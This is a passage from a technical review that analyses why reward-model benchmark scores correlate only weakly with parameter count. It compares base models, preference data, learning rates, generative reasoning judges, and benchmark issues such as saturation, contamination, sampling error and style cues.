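| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 76.3 |
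| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.4 |

The 1B Gemma model outscored a Qwen model seven times its size. Liu and colleagues don't explain the differences, and nobody seems to have run an experiment that would, but other results rule out some simple explanations.

Qwen is a poor base for reward models only in some setups. Qwen2.5 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B with both methods that Ahrabian and colleagues used. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, it trailed Llama by about six points on each dataset alone but led by half a point on the two combined. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain the ranking. Ahrabian and colleagues list 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 7B and 8 trillion for Gemma 2 9B, yet Gemma did much better on Skywork's data.

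On RewardBench 2, the Llama and Qwen3 models scored almost the same in Math (77.6 and 77.0). Llama's lead was largest on precise instruction following (66.2 against 49.1) and on RM-Bench's hard comparisons (86.5 against 70.1), where style is misleading. Its advantage therefore seems to lie more in checking constraints and ignoring style than in mathematical ability.

One possible cause is the learning rate, since Skywork used the same one for all its final models and it may have suited Llama better than Qwen. The data filter is another possible cause because it relied on Skywork's own reward models. Liu and colleagues describe a preliminary run that used Llama 3.1 8B. If the filtering models also used it, they may have kept the pairs that are easiest for a Llama-based model to learn from. Both explanations are guesses, but training Qwen3 8B at several learning rates would test the first,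 and repeating the filtering with a Qwen-based reward model would test the second.

### Learning rate and number of passes

The next table gives the RewardBench 2 scores for all nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes that Malik and colleagues tried with Tulu 3 8B SFT and the Tulu pairs.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
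| 0.000003 | 60.0 | **63.5** | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The best and worst combinations of learning rate and number of passes over the training data are 13.7 points apart. Extra passes helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. A high learning rate changes the weights more at each step, so repeated passes probably fit the model to quirks of the training pairs and erase some of what the base model had learned.

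Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the training data often helped, although developers have usually stopped after one to avoid overfitting. They identified the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these had been trained for two passes. A third pass brought no strong benefit in any setup they tried, so they dropped it from later experiments.

Differences of about a point in the table could be due to chance, but the difference between the middle and highest learning rates is far too large for that.

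### Which reward models resemble each other

Two reward models can have similar benchmark scores and still rank answers differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten leading models from RewardBench, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The study ranked every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, which the 2026 study of value biases also used, then measured how similar the rankings were for each pair of models.

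Two small models from one developer produced very different rankings. The 2B model, built on Gemma 2, had mostly slurs and words for violence near the bottom, while the 3B model, built on Llama 3.2, had mostly fragments of computer code there. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, a bias that a RewardBench score doesn't reveal.

Christian and colleagues tested four possible reasons why two models rank tokens alike: the same base model, the same developer, similar parameter counts and similar positions on the leaderboard. Each was a significant predictor by itself. When the researchers combined them, the best regression kept only leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05). Parameter count and developer added nothing significant.

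This evidence against size is weaker than it may seem. The three 27B models in the sample ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on RewardBench, the 8B models ranked between 10th and 20th, and the 2B model ranked 31st. Size and leaderboard position are so closely linked here that a regression on ten models can hardly separate their effects. The regression may also overstate the importance of position, because it used the whole table of correlations, which may have included each model's perfect correlation with itself. Similarity in position is 1 for those entries and at most 0.5 for any two different models, so it would predict the perfect correlations better than the other measures could.

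Other evidence supports the base model's role more firmly. In the 2026 study, Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed after training on identical preference data. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found a related effect. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they were trained on. The match between base model and policy model also matters in RLHF.

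### Comparing the effects

The RewardBench 2 experiments varied model size, data, base model and training settings and measured the results on one benchmark, so the effects of these factors are directly comparable. The standard deviation is the fairest basis for comparison, because a range tends to grow with the number of options tested.

| What varies | What stays the same | Range in points | Standard deviation |
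|---|---|---|---|
| Size: 8B or 70B | Model family and data (average of three pairs) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Data: Tulu, Skywork or both | Base model (average of five, 7B or 8B) | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Base model: seven of 7B or 8B | Data (both collections) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Settings: the two lower learning rates, one to three passes | Tulu 3 8B SFT and Tulu data | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| Settings: all nine combinations | Tulu 3 8B SFT and Tulu data | 13.7 | 4.2 |

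Size has the smallest effect in the table, but it is not far behind sensible variation in training settings. It looks much weaker on a leaderboard because all four factors vary at once. Suppose that half the entries have 8B parameters and half have 70B, that the four factors are unrelated, and that nobody uses the highest learning rate. The expected size correlation is then the standard deviation due to size divided by the total:

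$$r = \frac{1.7}{\sqrt{1.7^2 + 2.5^2 + 2.7^2 + 1.9^2}} \approx 0.4.$$

Squaring this correlation gives about 0.14, so size would account for about a seventh of the variation in scores. If only one entry in ten had 70B parameters, the standard deviation due to size would fall to 1.0 and the correlation to just over 0.2. These figures are rough, because four of the seven base models are post-trained versions of the same Llama model and real entries differ in other ways. But the estimated correlations are of the same order as those in the actual RewardBench 2 scores, which were 0.51 for the 24 earlier models and 0.28 with Skywork-V2 included.

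The gain from size is the same 3.3 points in both of these imaginary leaderboards.

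## Whether size matters more for reward models that reason in text

The estimated gain of three or four points per tenfold increase in parameters applies to reward models that score an answer in a single pass. Researchers have reported much larger gains for generative models that reason before giving a verdict. Larger base models may well reason better, but the gains also look large because many small reasoning models score far below scalar models of similar size.

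### How reasoning could make size more useful

A generative reward model can work through a problem before it judges the answers, while a scalar model scores them in a single pass. *RM-R1* instructs its model to classify each prompt as reasoning or chat. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the model writes its own solution and checks both answers against it. For chat, it writes weighted grading criteria and applies them. A 32B model solves more problems than a 7B model, so its own solution is more often right.

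Small models may also reason too poorly to benefit much. A judge choosing between two answers can easily be right for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' written critiques with human annotators' critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When a 7B RM-R1 model chose the better answer, its critique was flawed 44% of the time, versus 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

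### RM-R1 from 7B to 32B

The RM-R1 team trained two series of judges. The first started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which learned from about 8,700 reasoning examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The second started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate its large reasoning model R1, so it needed only the reinforcement learning.

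| Base model | Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 14B | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

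The Instruct series gained 11.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the distilled series gained 18.6. The one-pass ordinal reward models, which also use Qwen2.5, gained 5.8 over the same range, though on a partly different set of benchmarks.

Most of the distilled series' gain with size comes from the low score of its 7B model. From 14B to 32B, the series gained at a rate of only 5.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. DeepSeek built the 7B model on a version of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics and the two larger models on general versions, which probably explains why the 7B judge does well on RM-Bench's mathematics (83.9) but badly on RMB's everyday requests.

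*RM-R1* also reports a nearly linear trend, but in how much training improved each Instruct model relative to its untrained score. The researchers fitted a line to three model sizes and extended it to 3B and 72B. Three points are too few to rule out a curve that flattens above 32B.

Other measurements cast some doubt on whether larger models gain more from this training. On RewardBench, the 32B model rose from 85.8 to 91.4, a gain of 5.6 points. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 74.1 for the untrained 7B model, which would make its gain 11.1 points. The two teams used different prompts, so this comparison is rough.

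### Whether scalar models fail to scale

*RM-R1* contrasts its results with those of two pairs of scalar models, which it says show "no advantage of scaling". Both pairs are weak evidence for this. The 20B InternLM2 model beats the 7B one on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and their averages are almost equal only because it loses on RMB.

The other pair consists of Skywork's first 8B and 27B reward models. The 8B model leads by 2.8 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on RMB, but it is based on Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Gemma 2, so they differ in more than size. When Liu and colleagues tested updated versions of both models, the 27B model scored higher on six of seven benchmarks, including RMB, and averaged 71.2, compared with 69.1 for the 8B model.

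Scalar models trained on the same data improve with size, as the Skywork-V2 Qwen3 series and the 8B and 70B Llama pair show. It is unclear whether generative models improve faster with size.

### Large gains from a low starting point

Wang and colleagues concluded that size matters more for reward models that reason in text. They trained 7B and 32B judges from the DeepSeek-distilled models, rewarding them for correct verdicts and for critiques that resembled human ones. They then compared these judges with other generative and scalar models on seven test sets.

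| Model | Smaller size | Larger size | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, no reward training | 52.1 (7B) | 66.7 (32B) | 22.1 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 (7B) | 70.4 (32B) | 19.4 |
| RRM, another generative series | 58.9 (7B) | 70.1 (32B) | 16.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' judges | 63.4 (7B) | 73.0 (32B) | 14.4 |
| Scalar: Skywork and INF-ORM | 68.7 (8B) | 71.8 (70B) | 3.3 |

(The published average for the team's own 7B judge is 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.)

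The generative gains from 7B to 32B are roughly four to seven times the scalar gain, but they mostly let the generative models catch up. Every 7B generative model scored below all three 8B scalar models in the study, which ranged from 65.7 to 68.7. At 32B, RM-R1 and RRM still trailed the 70B scalar model, and the best generative judge led it by about a point.

The 7B models here have the same mathematics-specialized base as RM-R1's distilled series, and this base exaggerates the gain from size. The scalar comparison is also flawed because it pairs models from different developers and covers a higher size range, where gains tend to be smaller.

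Reward training also narrowed the gap between sizes. Without it, the 32B model led the 7B model by 14.6 points, but the lead fell to 12.8 with RM-R1's training and 9.5 with Wang and colleagues' method. Much of the apparently better scaling in generative reward models was therefore already present in the base models.

### J1 at 8B and 70B

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison within one generative series, between 8B and 70B Llama judges trained on the same 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. For chat prompts, the rejected answer was a language model's response to an altered version of the request, and for mathematics problems it was a wrong solution. As in RM-R1, reinforcement learning rewarded the judges for correct verdicts.

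The last column below gives the gains of the one-pass ordinal models from 7B to 72B where the benchmarks overlap.

| Benchmark | J1 8B | J1 70B | J1 gain per tenfold | One-pass gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60.3 | 66.3 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 72.9 | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 93.3 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 82.7 | 9.9 | – |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 60.0 | 19.1 | – |

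J1 gained more from size on all three shared benchmarks. The difference was widest on PPE's correctness tests, as one would expect if larger judges benefit from solving the problem themselves. A failed programming score for the 72B ordinal model explains some of that difference, but not most of it. The J1 judges also started from slightly different base models, Llama 3.1 for the 8B judge and the later Llama 3.3 for the 70B judge.

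The gain from size on JudgeBench depends heavily on the judgment format. A J1 judge normally sees both answers together, so it loses credit on JudgeBench whenever its verdict changes with their order. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions that reason about one answer at a time and score it, so order can't affect them. Those versions scored 57.7 at 8B and 60.0 at 70B. The larger model's advantage was only 2.3 points, compared with 18.0 in the usual format, which suggests that the usual 8B judge lost many points because its verdicts changed with the order. On PPE's correctness tests, the larger one-at-a-time judge kept a clear lead, scoring 65.0 against 53.8 for the smaller one.

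### Small reasoning models that beat larger ones

Some small generative models outscore much larger ones, as some small scalar models do. Anugraha and colleagues trained their R3 judges on about 14,000 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Their 4B model scored 80.6 on RM-Bench, while the 32B RM-R1 Instruct model scored 79.1. The 4B model scored higher on mathematics (93.0 against 80.2) and code (74.7 against 66.8) but about seven points lower on both chat and safety. It also scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench.

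The 4B model's advantage came largely from a newer base. Untrained Qwen3 4B scored 74.0 on RM-Bench, compared with 58.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. After both received the same R3 training, the 4B model still led by 5.4 points. R3 4B also beat RISE, a 32B judge, on two tests of whether a single answer is correct, but untrained Qwen3 4B had beaten it on both too.

Within the R3 series, RM-Bench scores rose only modestly with size, from 80.6 at 4B to 81.4 at 8B and 84.0 at 14B. The 0.8-point gain from 4B to 8B is slightly less than the 1.0 point that Skywork's scalar Qwen3 models gained over the same step, so reasoning in text doesn't guarantee a larger benefit from size.

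The 4B and 8B models in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* give an immediate verdict and write out their reasoning only when their confidence is low. They averaged 81.4 and 84.3 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, above the 78.7 listed for J1 70B.

But the two teams scored JudgeBench differently. J1 was credited only when its verdict was correct in both response orders, whereas the fast-slow models were scored on each order separately. With each order scored separately, J1 70B gets about 70.8 on JudgeBench instead of 60.0, and its three-benchmark average becomes 82.3. The 8B fast-slow model still beats that average, but the 4B model no longer does.

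### Computation per judgment

Parameter count understates the cost of a model that writes before it decides. A common estimate is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a judge with $N$ parameters that reads $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $k$ separate judgments of $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens each, the total is roughly

$$C \approx 2N\,(T_{\text{in}} + k\,T_{\text{out}}).$$

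Suppose the prompt and answers take 1,000 tokens and each judgment takes 500, about the length J1's judgments settled at during training. An 8B judge needs 24 trillion operations for one judgment, and a 70B judge needs 210 trillion. If the 8B judge writes 32 judgments and takes a majority vote, it needs 272 trillion, more than the 70B judge needs for one judgment.

When Whitehouse and colleagues tested this kind of voting, using 32 samples raised the 8B judge's overall PPE score from 59.8 to 61.3, still far below the 69.6 that the 70B judge reached with a single judgment.

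Longer reasoning may be a better use of computation than a larger model. RM-R1 trained and tested a 14B judge with token limits from 512 to 8,192, and the judge's accuracy rose with the limit.

Writing out reasoning also takes much longer than the operation count suggests, because a model produces tokens one at a time. In the fast-slow experiments, the 8B model took 0.12 seconds for an immediate verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one. The 4B model took 21 seconds to reason, about 180 times as long as the 8B model's immediate verdict, so ranking the two by parameter count would give a misleading picture of their running times.

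Training data also differs widely between studies. Skywork's 4B scalar model beats J1 70B on both halves of PPE, but it was trained on more than a thousand times as many preference pairs.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To show that reasoning makes size more valuable, an experiment has to compare the gain from size with reasoning to the gain without it. The fast-slow models come closest to allowing this comparison because each can judge with or without reasoning, and both sizes were trained on the same 20,000 examples.

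| Benchmark | Immediate verdict, 4B | Immediate verdict, 8B | Reasoned verdict, 4B | Reasoned verdict, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.9 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 77.7 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 67.0 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| **Average** | **76.9** | **77.6** | **81.5** | **84.2** |

The difference between the two gains is

$$(84.2 - 81.5) - (77.6 - 76.9) = 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

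That supports the claim, but most of the difference comes from JudgeBench, where the 8B model's immediate verdicts were worse than the 4B model's. Without JudgeBench, the difference shrinks to 0.4 points. JudgeBench is small enough that chance could easily have produced the gap there.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 judges of creative writing at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B, using labels from a 32B evaluator. Judges that reasoned were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size, but the margin varied.

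As Raychev and colleagues point out, the judges being compared differ in training method as well as format. The answer-only judges learned directly from the labels, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning. Training method matters a great deal, since a 4B reasoning judge reached 64.7% accuracy when it was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

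A fair test would train scalar and reasoning models on the same preference pairs, starting from the same base models at four or more sizes from about 1B to 70B parameters. It would tune every model equally and use the same rule for answer order. Reasoning models would still use more computation, so the test should also compare the two types at equal computation per judgment, for example by comparing a large scalar model with a smaller reasoning model.

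## What tests of the benchmarks reveal about the weak size correlation

Reward models score higher when developers choose a larger base model from the same family, yet parameter count and leaderboard score correlate only weakly. Differences in preference data, base models and training settings explain much of this mismatch, but the benchmarks may also contribute. For example, top scores may already be close to the maximum, or developers may have trained on the test items. Published scores allow rough checks of these explanations. The clearest problem is that an overall score averages results on skills that improve with size and skills that don't.

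### Opposite trends inside one average

When Malik and colleagues trained 8B and 70B reward models on the same preference pairs, the 70B model's overall RewardBench 2 score was 2.7 to 4.0 points higher each time. Scores in individual domains changed much more, with some rising and others falling.

| Change from 8B to 70B | Llama Instruct, both collections | Tulu SFT, both collections | Tulu SFT, Tulu data only |
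|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | +7.0 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| Math | +8.2 | +9.9 | +3.3 |
| Ties | +11.9 | +22.5 | +17.0 |
| Safety | −1.2 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | −2.5 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Focus | −4.2 | −11.1 | −8.1 |
| **Average, domains weighted equally** | **+3.3** | **+4.0** | **+2.7** |
| **Average, prompts weighted equally** | **+1.6** | **+0.3** | **+0.7** |

In the Llama pair, the 70B model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller model. It scored an average of 9.0 points higher on Factuality, Math and Ties, but an average of 2.6 points lower on the other three domains. The overall gain therefore depends on how the benchmark combines its domains. In the official score, the 102 prompts in Ties together count as much as the 495 in Focus. Counting every prompt equally would also be valid, and would shrink the 70B models' advantage to between 0.3 and 1.6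 points.

Some of the domain changes are too small to trust. The losses in precise instruction following amount to three to five prompts out of 160. In the Llama pair, only the changes in Factuality, Focus and Ties exceed a 95% margin of error that treats the two models' results as independent, and Focus barely does. The gains in Factuality, Math and Ties and the losses in Focus are more believable because they appear in all three pairs.

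Reward models from other developers show a similar split. INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters, while URM and Skywork's first Llama model have 8 billion. All three use Llama 3.1 and either come from Skywork's first series or borrow from it. INF-ORM outscores the average of the two 8B models by 4.8 points on Factuality, about 6.5 on Math and 10.9 on Ties, but scores 6.6 points lower on Focus.

The larger models' losses in Focus may come from training settings, since it would be odd if larger models were worse at noticing that an answer is off topic. When Malik and colleagues gave 7B and 8B models a second pass through the data at the middle learning rate, Focus rose by 11 to 13 points in all three setups they tried. (The column headings in the published table of these results are out of order, but its rows match the main results.) The 70B models, which the team tuned less, may have needed more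 training to do well on Focus. Among Skywork's second-generation Qwen3 models, Focus rose from 79.4 at 0.6B to 96.6 at 4B and then stayed level at 8B.

Changing the preference data also has opposite effects on Focus and Factuality, which partly cancel in the overall score. Switching from the Tulu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised Focus by 7 to 22 points across the five 7B and 8B base models, with the largest gain for Tulu SFT, but lowered Factuality by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Overall scores rose by only 0.8 to 4.0 points. The choice of data affects Focus far more than size does. The two effects are closer on Factuality, where going to 70B makes up about half of that loss.

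### Saturation

Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with higher scores on newer benchmarks. The table sorts their 24 earlier reward models by RewardBench score, and its last column averages scores on RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE.

| RewardBench score | Models | RewardBench 2 | Other five benchmarks |
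|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85 | 6 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| 85 to 90 | 4 | 59.2 | 63.8 |
| 90 to 94 | 10 | 70.3 | 64.4 |
| Above 94 | 4 | 75.3 | 64.4 |

Progress on RewardBench carried over to RewardBench 2, which the same institute built, but hardly to the other five benchmarks, where the top and bottom groups differ by less than two points. The mismatch between benchmarks is even larger for individual models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B beat the older Starling-RM-34B on RewardBench, 94.4 to 80.8, but lost to it on RMB, 53.4 to 72.0.

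Saturation explains little of the weak size correlation. Scores near the maximum can make a real advantage look small. INF-ORM scores 95.1 on RewardBench, only two points above the best 8B model of its generation, but makes 29% fewer errors. If this compression were the main cause, the correlation would be clearly stronger on benchmarks with more room at the top. Among the 24 earlier models, however, it is only slightly higher on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and it is lower on RM-Bench. The best scores in that group are 76.7 on RewardBench 2 and 75.4 on RM-Bench, so neither benchmark is close to saturated.

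A test can also be too hard to separate large models from small ones. On RewardBench 2's precise instruction following test, where guessing would give a score of 25, the earlier scalar models near the top of the leaderboard score between 35 and 45, whether they have 8, 27 or 70 billion parameters. Only Skywork's second-generation Llama 8B models score well above that range, at more than 66.

### Tuning to the test

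Many of RewardBench's leading models are closely related. Several, for example, are variants of Skywork's 27B Gemma model that other teams made by changing its loss function. Liu and colleagues found that none of these variants beat the best original model on the seven-benchmark average, but they caution that this may not hold for other models.

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the variants, scored 0.1 points higher than the updated Skywork model on RewardBench and 1.4 higher on RewardBench 2, but 16.0 lower on RMB and 11.3 lower on PPE's human votes. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best RewardBench score could produce this pattern without training on any test items. The model is large but has a low average score, so leaving it out raises the size correlation for the 24 earlier models from 0.61 to 0.67.

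Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for outside models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They took this as a possible sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

The size of that difference depends on the choice of models. Malik and colleagues published scores on both benchmarks for 17 of their own models, including three with reversed training labels. The very low scores of those three push the correlations toward 1.

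| Benchmarks compared | 17 Ai2 models | 14 Ai2 models, normal labels | 24 outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench and RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Without the reversed-label models, the two RewardBench versions agree about equally well in both groups. Agreement with RM-Bench differs more between the groups, which fits the suspicion of tuning, but 14 models are too few to rule out chance.

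Tuning can strengthen or weaken the correlation between size and score. Small models take less compute to tune, which favors them, but the QRM case shows that developers can also tune a large model until its RewardBench score is a poor guide to its other abilities.

### Contamination

Skywork's second-generation models learned from public preference pairs, so their training data may contain test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. If contamination raised their scores, it would help explain why the size correlation disappears when the comparison includes these small models alongside the older, larger ones.

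Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces (a 13-gram) with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. The script they used had already removed RewardBench items from other preference datasets, so overlap was a known problem before this project. About 23% of the pairs the filter flagged were false positives.

A 13-gram filter cannot flag a prompt with fewer than 13 words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" from RewardBench 2. Prompts in RM-Bench's safety domain average 13 word pieces, so many are also too short. The team later searched for shared 5- to 13-grams in both prompts and answers. They used a 235B Qwen3 model to review the new matches, and it classified none as real contamination.

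This second check covers most short prompts, but searching for matching text still misses reworded items. The scores provide weak evidence of contamination. Skywork's 8B Llama model leads INF-ORM by 7.6 points on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were previously unreleased, and by about 10 to 19 points on RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and PPE's correctness tests, which reuse public prompts. Contamination could explain the larger leads, but so could differences in what the benchmarks test.

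Even real contamination doesn't necessarily change a ranking. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested 47 public language models on questions from four general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and on paraphrases of those questions. A model that has memorized a question should do better on the original wording, while a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

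The rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect contamination. Two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions fell 10 and 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when some models gained about 16 percentage points more from contamination than others. In 95% of the real cases, the difference was 3.5 points or less.

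Xiao and Cheng did not test reward models, but there are good reasons to expect reward model rankings to be less stable. General language models learn from broadly similar web text, so contamination tends to raise all their scores together. Reward model developers choose their own preference datasets, so one dataset may contain test items that another lacks. Training on a leaked preference pair also teaches the reward model which answer to prefer, much as the deliberately contaminated models learned the answers to their test.

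*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top five models on RewardBench 2 span about five points and the top ten about eight. If contamination in a single dataset changed a model's score by a few points, the model could therefore move several places.

Reward models trained on the same data would share any contamination, so it should have little effect on how they rank against one another. All eight Skywork-V2 models were trained on the same curated preference pairs, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the strong size correlation within that series, unless larger models memorize more. Contamination could still explain part of the series' lead over older models.

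A paraphrase test for reward models would be fairly easy to run because ReWordBench, a benchmark that Malik and colleagues describe, already rewrites RewardBench items with paraphrases and typos. Comparing each model's scores on the original and rewritten items would show whether small top-ranked models lose more than large ones, although general sensitivity to wording would also lower some scores.

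### Sampling error

A benchmark uses a limited number of prompts, and another set of equally good prompts would give somewhat different scores. RewardBench 2 averages six domain scores, so the standard error of the overall score is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}},$$

where $p_d$ is the score in domain $d$, written as a proportion, and $n_d$ is the number of prompts. The table applies this to the 8B Llama Instruct model that Malik and colleagues trained on both collections. Ties has its own scoring rule, so its standard error is approximate.

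| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |
| **Overall** | **1,865** | **72.8** | **1.2** |

The 95% margin of error is 2.4 points either way (1.96 standard errors). Precise instruction following, Math and Ties together contain fewer than a quarter of the prompts but account for about 86% of the uncertainty.

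The same method gives a margin of 3.2 points for the difference between this model and its 70B counterpart, and the actual gap is 3.3 points. The margin is too wide, because both models answered the same prompts and probably failed many of the same ones. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 2.3 points. Even then, comparing a single pair of models can only just detect the typical gain from 8B to 70B on this benchmark.

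Sampling error also makes exact ranks unreliable. In the ranking that Malik and colleagues published, the models in 8th to 16th place score within two points of one another, and they include models with 3, 4, 27 and 70 billion parameters. Their order could easily change with a new set of prompts.

This doesn't mean that sampling error explains the weak size correlation. Random noise reduces a correlation according to

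$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}}.$$

The RewardBench 2 scores of the 24 earlier models have a standard deviation of 10.0 points, compared with a standard error of about 1.2, so noise lowers the correlation with model size by only about 1%. Sampling error matters when comparing models ranked next to each other, but it hardly affects the trend across a group this varied.

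JudgeBench is much smaller, so its scores are less precise. A single score has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the standard deviation across the 24 models' scores is barely larger, at 2.8 points. JudgeBench alone therefore provides very little evidence about how size relates to performance within this group.

### Label errors and style cues

Some benchmark items probably have the wrong answer marked as correct. Malik and colleagues describe how they checked their labels but do not report an error rate. On a benchmark with pairs of answers, suppose that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is $a$ would then score

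$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a.$$

If a random 5% of labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 9. All other gaps between scores shrink by the same proportion, so the correlation between size and score stays the same apart from a little extra noise. Random label errors therefore can't make size look unimportant compared with other factors.

Systematic labeling errors could weaken the correlation between parameter count and score. GPT-4o labeled the Factuality items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the labels. About 30% of the items were dropped because the two disagreed. These may well have been the items that required the most knowledge, where a larger reward model would have had the greatest advantage. If both judges made the same factual error, the benchmark would also penalize any reward model that judged the item correctly.

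The way Malik and colleagues produced wrong answers may also reduce the advantage of size. For more than half of the Factuality items, they told a language model to insert subtle errors, which reward models caught more easily than mistakes that language models had made on their own. A test with only natural mistakes might therefore show a larger benefit from size, but they did not publish separate results by model size.

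Style cues have a clearer connection to size. When the better answer also looks better, a small model can choose it without evaluating the content well. RM-Bench separates these cases from others by difficulty level, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork reported scores at each level for their Qwen3 series.

| RM-Bench comparisons | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gain per tenfold | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
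| Easy: style favors the correct answer | 90.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 | 92.1 |
| Normal: same style | 78.0 | 85.7 | 6.8 | 80.0 |
| Hard: style favors the wrong answer | 54.8 | 70.1 | 13.6 | 54.0 |

Increasing model size improves accuracy almost ten times as much on the hard comparisons as on the easy ones. A benchmark whose correct answers usually look better will therefore understate the benefit of size. But size alone is not enough, since the larger INF-ORM, which was trained on older data, does no better than Skywork's 0.6B model when style is misleading. In the original RM-Bench results from Liu and colleagues, the first 8B Skywork model led the overall ranking but got only 28.4% of the hard mathematics comparisons and 30.7% of the hard code comparisons right.

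Fein and colleagues tested a different kind of misleading cue by taking questions that a reward model could answer correctly and adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. Skywork's 0.6B Qwen3 model preferred the user's wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8B version. Size therefore greatly improved resistance to this cue, which the leaderboards do not measure directly.

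Two other 8B models did worse than the 8B Qwen3 model in the same test. Skywork's Llama model, the leader on RewardBench 2, preferred the wrong answer 31% of the time, and Ai2's Llama model did so 58% of the time. The base model and training data evidently matter too. Two sizes in one series are also weak evidence for a trend with size.

### Social bias

A high leaderboard score is also weak evidence about some social biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and DPO-trained chatbots on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and stereotypes. To measure stereotyping, they gave each model a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it.

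Among the 24 models with published RewardBench results, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the tests of safety, morality and ethics. Their correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the opposite. A single average could hide these differences, as with the RewardBench 2 domains. Skywork's first-generation 8B model looked almost neutral overall because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes nearly canceled its avoidance of racial and religious ones.

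INF-ORM had the highest RewardBench score of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely, and it was the only one above 8B parameters.

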